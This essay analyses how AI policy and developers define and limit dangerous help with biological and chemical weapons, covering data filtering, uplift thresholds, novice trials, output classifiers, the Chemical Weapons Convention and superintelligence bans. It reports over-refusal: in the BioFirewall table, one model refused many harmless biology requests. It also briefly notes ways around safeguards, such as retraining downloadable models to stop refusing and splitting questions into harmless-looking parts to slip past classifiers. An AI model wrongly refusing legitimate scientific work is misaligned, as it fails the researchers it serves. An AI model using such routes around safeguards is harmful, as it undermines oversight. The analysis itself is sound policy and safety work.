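Someone has to decide what counts as dangerous help. Schuett rated capability-based definitions as precise and practicable, but the example was a machine's ability to manipulate its surroundings, which is easy to observe. Dangerous help is harder to identify because it depends on the person as well as the model. An explanation that tells a virologist nothing new might give a student essential help.

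### Rules about uses and rules about models

Wang and colleagues argue that legislators should generally regulate how people use AI and what results, whichever model they use. Their main reason is that the uses of a general-purpose model have no shared purpose. A regulator of hiring software can check whether it discriminates. But a model that also writes children's stories, drafts contracts and fixes code raises a different concern in each job, so a rule for the whole model can't account for the details that make any one use dangerous. The rule has to be based on technical properties instead, such as training compute.

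They would accept a rule based on technical properties only if it meets all of these conditions:

- A rule about uses and consequences is demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
- The risk is severe and plausible, and it comes from the existence and configuration of the technology.
- The benefits of the technical rule outweigh its harms.

The main objection to regulating uses is that punishment comes too late for a catastrophe. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, acknowledging that remedies after the fact may be inadequate for catastrophic or irreversible harm. They compare the problem with nuclear safety, where governments restrict access to materials without waiting for a meltdown. Biological weapons seem to meet the first condition for the same reason. Making one is already illegal in most countries, and another law against it is unlikely to deter someone willing to start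 a pandemic.

The second condition is harder to apply. Wang and colleagues want evidence that the harm is plausible, but note that catastrophic harms have little or no history from which to estimate a probability. Legislators may act too late if they insist on strong evidence, but could justify almost any technical rule if they accept any coherent story.

Another recommendation is for regulators to look at the whole "risk chain", the sequence of steps from an intention to a harm. For a biological weapon, the chain runs from the idea through a pathogen's genetic data to a live organism that someone grows, tests and releases. Several steps need special materials or equipment, so governments can screen orders and license researchers. These controls work whether the buyer took advice from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague, so they are much harder to avoid by switching to another source of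 advice.

AI could also weaken such controls. Wang and colleagues worry that it might help people find alternatives to restricted materials. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one. If the barrier is not absolute, limits on the model would add some protection, and whether the third condition is met would depend on how much those limits hinder legitimate users.

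### Removing the knowledge

The most direct way to limit a model is to keep it from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text. For others, they first removed biology documents that might be relevant to weapons.

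Their full filter worked in two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and kept any document with fewer than two of them.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list caught. This was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a final phase that used more specialized text. With the second stage added, they removed 4.96% in the final phase. The second stage therefore cleared nearly half of the documents the word list had caught in that phase, which shows roughly how over-inclusive the list was.

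The researchers then tested the models on biology questions that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They had trained the unfiltered model until it answered about 50% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing among four options would give 25%. In a harder version that did not show the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

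The effects of filtering also lasted longer than those of other methods when the researchers tried to undo them. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. This matters most for downloadable models, because users can retrain them to stop refusing, but removing a refusal does not give a model knowledge it never learned.

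However, the filtered models performed well when the researchers gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer. A user could therefore supply the missing information by pasting in a paper or connecting the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little in such cases, because the user could have searched for the information directly. That is reasonable for their test, in which the abstract was meant to make each question trivial even for a non-expert. It is less convincing for difficult papers, since people use these models to explain them.

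Filtering guards against several substitutes that a refusal does not, including rewording the question and running a private copy of the model. It does not guard against supplied documents, retraining on a large enough collection of the missing material, or another developer's unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be the main obstacle to retraining, because computing is cheap by comparison. The data and questions for their stand-in test cost over $200,000, according to its creators.

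Developers may be able to make removed knowledge even harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training models to do badly on medical text at intervals during their main training. For a model with one billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Medicine is a convenient subject for an experiment, but removing medical knowledge would make a model less useful to hospitals.

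These experiments used small models, and O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to plan a project. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology left in after filtering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because specific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up a habit such as rudeness from almost anywhere.

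A broad field contains much useful science, though. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that most leading developers already do some basic filtering, and that removing whole documents can discard good material along with the bad. It proposes filtering individual tokens instead. O'Brien and colleagues propose another way to reduce this loss for models that run on a company's own servers. The company could leave sensitive biology out of the model and put it in a separate database that only trusted users could search. The model's ability to use supplied information, which is a weakness in a downloadable model, would then be useful.

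### Thresholds based on help to weapon makers

Filtering defines danger by the subject of the training text, a technical proxy for what the model can do. The largest American developers also try to define the capability itself. They set a threshold for "uplift", the ability a model gives someone beyond what that person could do without it, and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches the threshold.

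Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts biological and chemical capabilities in one category, with a "High" level that concerns novices. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do | Baseline in the definition |
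|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Create or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Do work that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
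| Google, uplift level 1 | People or groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

Measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline. If a company compared each new model with everything already on the market, the measured uplift could be close to zero every time, even as all the models became more dangerous. A fixed baseline, such as people working without AI, avoids this problem, but the test becomes less realistic as fewer people work that way.

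The wording also doesn't specify how much help is too much. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling either 0.01% of novices or all of them to create a threat. Suppose that one determined novice in 10,000 could make a weapon using the internet alone, and one in 1,000 could do it with a model. The model makes success ten times as likely, yet 99.9% of novices still fail. If 2,000 people try, the expected number of successes rises from 0.2 to 2. A company would see a serious problem if it looked at the total number of successes, but not if it looked only at the typical novice.

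### How researchers measure uplift

The usual method is to give similar people the same tasks, let some of them use a model and compare the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models. Participants had eight weeks to work through tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus.

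Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with models multiplying the completion rate by anything from about a quarter to more than two and a half. But people with models got further on average, and they reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps more often than people without them. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range included no benefit.

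Tests on a computer produced very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two results are compatible because a model can answer a written problem but can't do the physical work of an experiment. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

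Neither study settles whether a model released today crosses a threshold. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and current ones are considerably stronger. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so testing novices who ask a model questions may understate the risk from an AI agent that does more of the work itself. Written tests may also overstate the risk, because success on them may not carry over to a laboratory.

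A direct test of the rare success in the earlier example would need thousands of participants, because in a trial of 150 people, probably nobody in either group would succeed. Asking participants to make a real weapon would also be dangerous, so researchers have to use harmless stand-ins.

Companies admit they cannot yet apply these thresholds mechanically. Anthropic says it cannot specify in much detail which evaluations will show whether a model has passed one. Google expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis. OpenAI's safety report *ChatGPT agent* treats the product, which can act on a user's behalf, as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI later decided it could not rule out that another model had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks.

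The practical threshold is therefore closer to "we cannot show that the model is safe" than to "the model provides uplift". This reduces the chance of missing a dangerous model, but it gives a lot of discretion to the company, which also writes the definition. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023 and revised the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, saying the new wording better tracked the threat. Frequent revision makes the definition flexible, in Schuett's sense, but outsiders have to check whether the evidence justifies each change or the change merely suits the company.

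Unlike a compute threshold, a threshold based on uplift applies however the developer achieved the capability, which is a large advantage. It covers models that gained the capability through better algorithms or distillation as well as those that gained it through a huge training run. Google also tries to test models with the extra software and computation that users are likely to add.

The thresholds still don't cover help they don't describe, such as several tools that are each below the threshold but are used together. They also bind only the company that adopts them, so a user can switch to another company's model. When Google decides whether to release a model, it considers the added risk likely to be low if a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards is already public. As with face matching, this reasoning is correct for a single release but lowers the standard if every company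 follows it.

### Blocking the answers

Once a company decides that a model needs protection, its main tool is often a classifier, a separate program that reads a conversation and stops answers that look dangerous. This is mostly an output-based control, although it also uses the question. It applies whether the model learned the dangerous fact in training, found it online or read it in a document the user supplied, so it covers the main gap in data filtering.

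The computation that classifiers require has fallen quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two generations of Anthropic's system. The older one added 23% to the computation needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. In the new one, a check that takes very little computation reads signals from inside the model during every conversation and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate classifier. The new system flagged 0.05% of conversations in a trial on real traffic.

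The researchers report that the new system uses a fortieth as much computation as a single-classifier baseline, which used about 50% more than the older system. If those ratios hold in general use, the extra computation is about 23% × 1.5 / 40, or just under 1%. Determined attackers have sometimes got past safeguards of this kind, so developers combine them with other measures.

In a million conversations, the new system would flag about 500, compared with 3,800 for the old one. Some of those 500 users may have been asking for help with a weapon, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of traffic that the system would wrongly refuse. But the refusals are not spread evenly across users. If one conversation in 1,000 concerned advanced biology and all the flags fell on those conversations, the system would stop half of them and none of the others.

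*BioFirewall* (2026) gives some idea of how refusals affect specialists. It asked three Claude models to judge whether biological sequences were hazardous, and some refused to engage.

| Model | Refused for toxins | Refused for harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

The refusals could have come from the models' own training or from a separate classifier, so they don't directly measure how well classifiers work. They do show that the rate can be low across all traffic but high in one field. Opus 4.8 refused toxins nearly as often as Sonnet 5 but refused far fewer harmless sequences, so at least some of Sonnet 5's wrongful refusals look avoidable.

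The formula from the identification example, which weighs the harm a refusal prevents against the harm it does to harmless users, helps explain why companies accept such drawbacks. Suppose one request in a million is harmful, but answering it does 100 million times as much damage as one wrongful refusal. If the user could do 90% of that damage without the answer, answering adds an expected harm of 10 per request, counting a wrongful refusal as 1. Refusing adds about 1, so the model should refuse. If the user could do 99.5% of the damage without the answer, answering adds only 0.5, so refusing does more harm than answering.

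How much classifiers limit access to dangerous information depends on what other sources are available. They cover only models that run on a company's own servers, so users can still turn to downloadable models, rival services, textbooks and human experts. They may also miss a series of questions that each look harmless, unless the company examines a user's activity as a whole. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers, which reduces the burden on scientists but makes the company responsible for deciding whom to trust.

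### The Chemical Weapons Convention's two definitions

Governments faced a similar problem with chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and now has 193 member states, combines a broad test of what a chemical is intended for with detailed lists of chemicals.

Under the broad test, the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical or ingredient for making one counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Where the chemical came from and how it was made don't matter. The chlorine that a factory holds to purify water would therefore become a chemical weapon if an army put it in a bomb.

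The lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals countries must declare and which sites inspectors visit.

| Schedule | What it covers | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin | A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for a few permitted purposes |
| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk and have only limited commercial uses | Declarations and inspections above set quantities |
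| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene | Lighter declarations and inspections |

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans new nerve agents as weapons even if its schedules don't list them. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, which was not in the schedules. Its use already breached the convention, and member states added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 the following year. Chlorine is still not in the schedules because it is so common, but international investigators have been able to treat its use in Syria as the use of a chemical weapon.

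The purpose test depends on intent, which inspectors can't see. The schedules make up for this by giving them something they can check, such as whether a factory has declared its phosgene. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, has a similar purpose test but no schedules or inspection system, so it is much harder to tell whether countries obey it.

An AI law could copy this structure by banning the development, supply or use of any AI system to make such weapons, whatever the technique, and adding a schedule of models that need testing, filtering or classifiers. Regulators could update the schedule as methods changed, and a developer who found a gap in it would still be subject to the general ban. Britain's drug laws similarly combine a ban on supplying substances defined by their effect with lists of drug names and chemical structures.

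The comparison is limited because a model has no equivalent of quantity as evidence of purpose. A tonne of a nerve agent is good evidence of a military purpose because no medical use requires that much, but the same copy of a model may help both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist. The purpose test would apply easily to someone who built a model specifically to design weapons, but much less easily to the developer of a general model who knows that a few of its millions of users have bad intentions. For that developer, most of the useful obligations would have to be in the schedule.

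### Two ways to ban superintelligence

Proposals to ban superintelligence face the same choice between a broad description and measurable limits. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a Statement on Superintelligence, whose introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories, who included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people could develop it safely and controllably.

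This definition is based on capability, so a developer could not avoid it by changing the architecture or using less compute. But developers could not use it to determine when to stop. Tests might show that a finished model outperforms people at nearly everything, but a ban on development has to apply before the model exists. A company could train a model to be a better programmer and discover only afterwards how much else it could do. It is also unclear whether a system that far surpasses people in science and strategy but writes poor novels would meet the "essentially all" threshold. A short public statement can reasonably leave these details to legislators, and people who disagree about them can still sign it.

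In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require monitoring of those above 10^22, and have governments track AI chips so that inspectors could verify compliance. People could keep using existing AI applications.

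The draft deliberately sets the limit on training far below anything it classes as superintelligent. The limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, whose training took more than three times as many operations. It is over-inclusive in return for a wide margin of safety and a number that inspectors can check.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limit on compute less effective every year. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take under 10^24 in about four and a half years. The restrictions are also meant to stop research that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as work on spreading a training run across many small sites that inspectors do not monitor.

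Restricting research closes off the most important substitute for compute, but it also makes the ban more burdensome. A method that makes training cheaper could help someone build a superintelligence or help a university build a small model for reading medical scans. Research is also harder to monitor than hardware, since inspectors can count the chips in a building but a new algorithm can be sent in an email. Officials would have to decide which projects were dangerous by predicting what other people might do with the results, and a fixed limit on compute was supposed to spare them that judgment.
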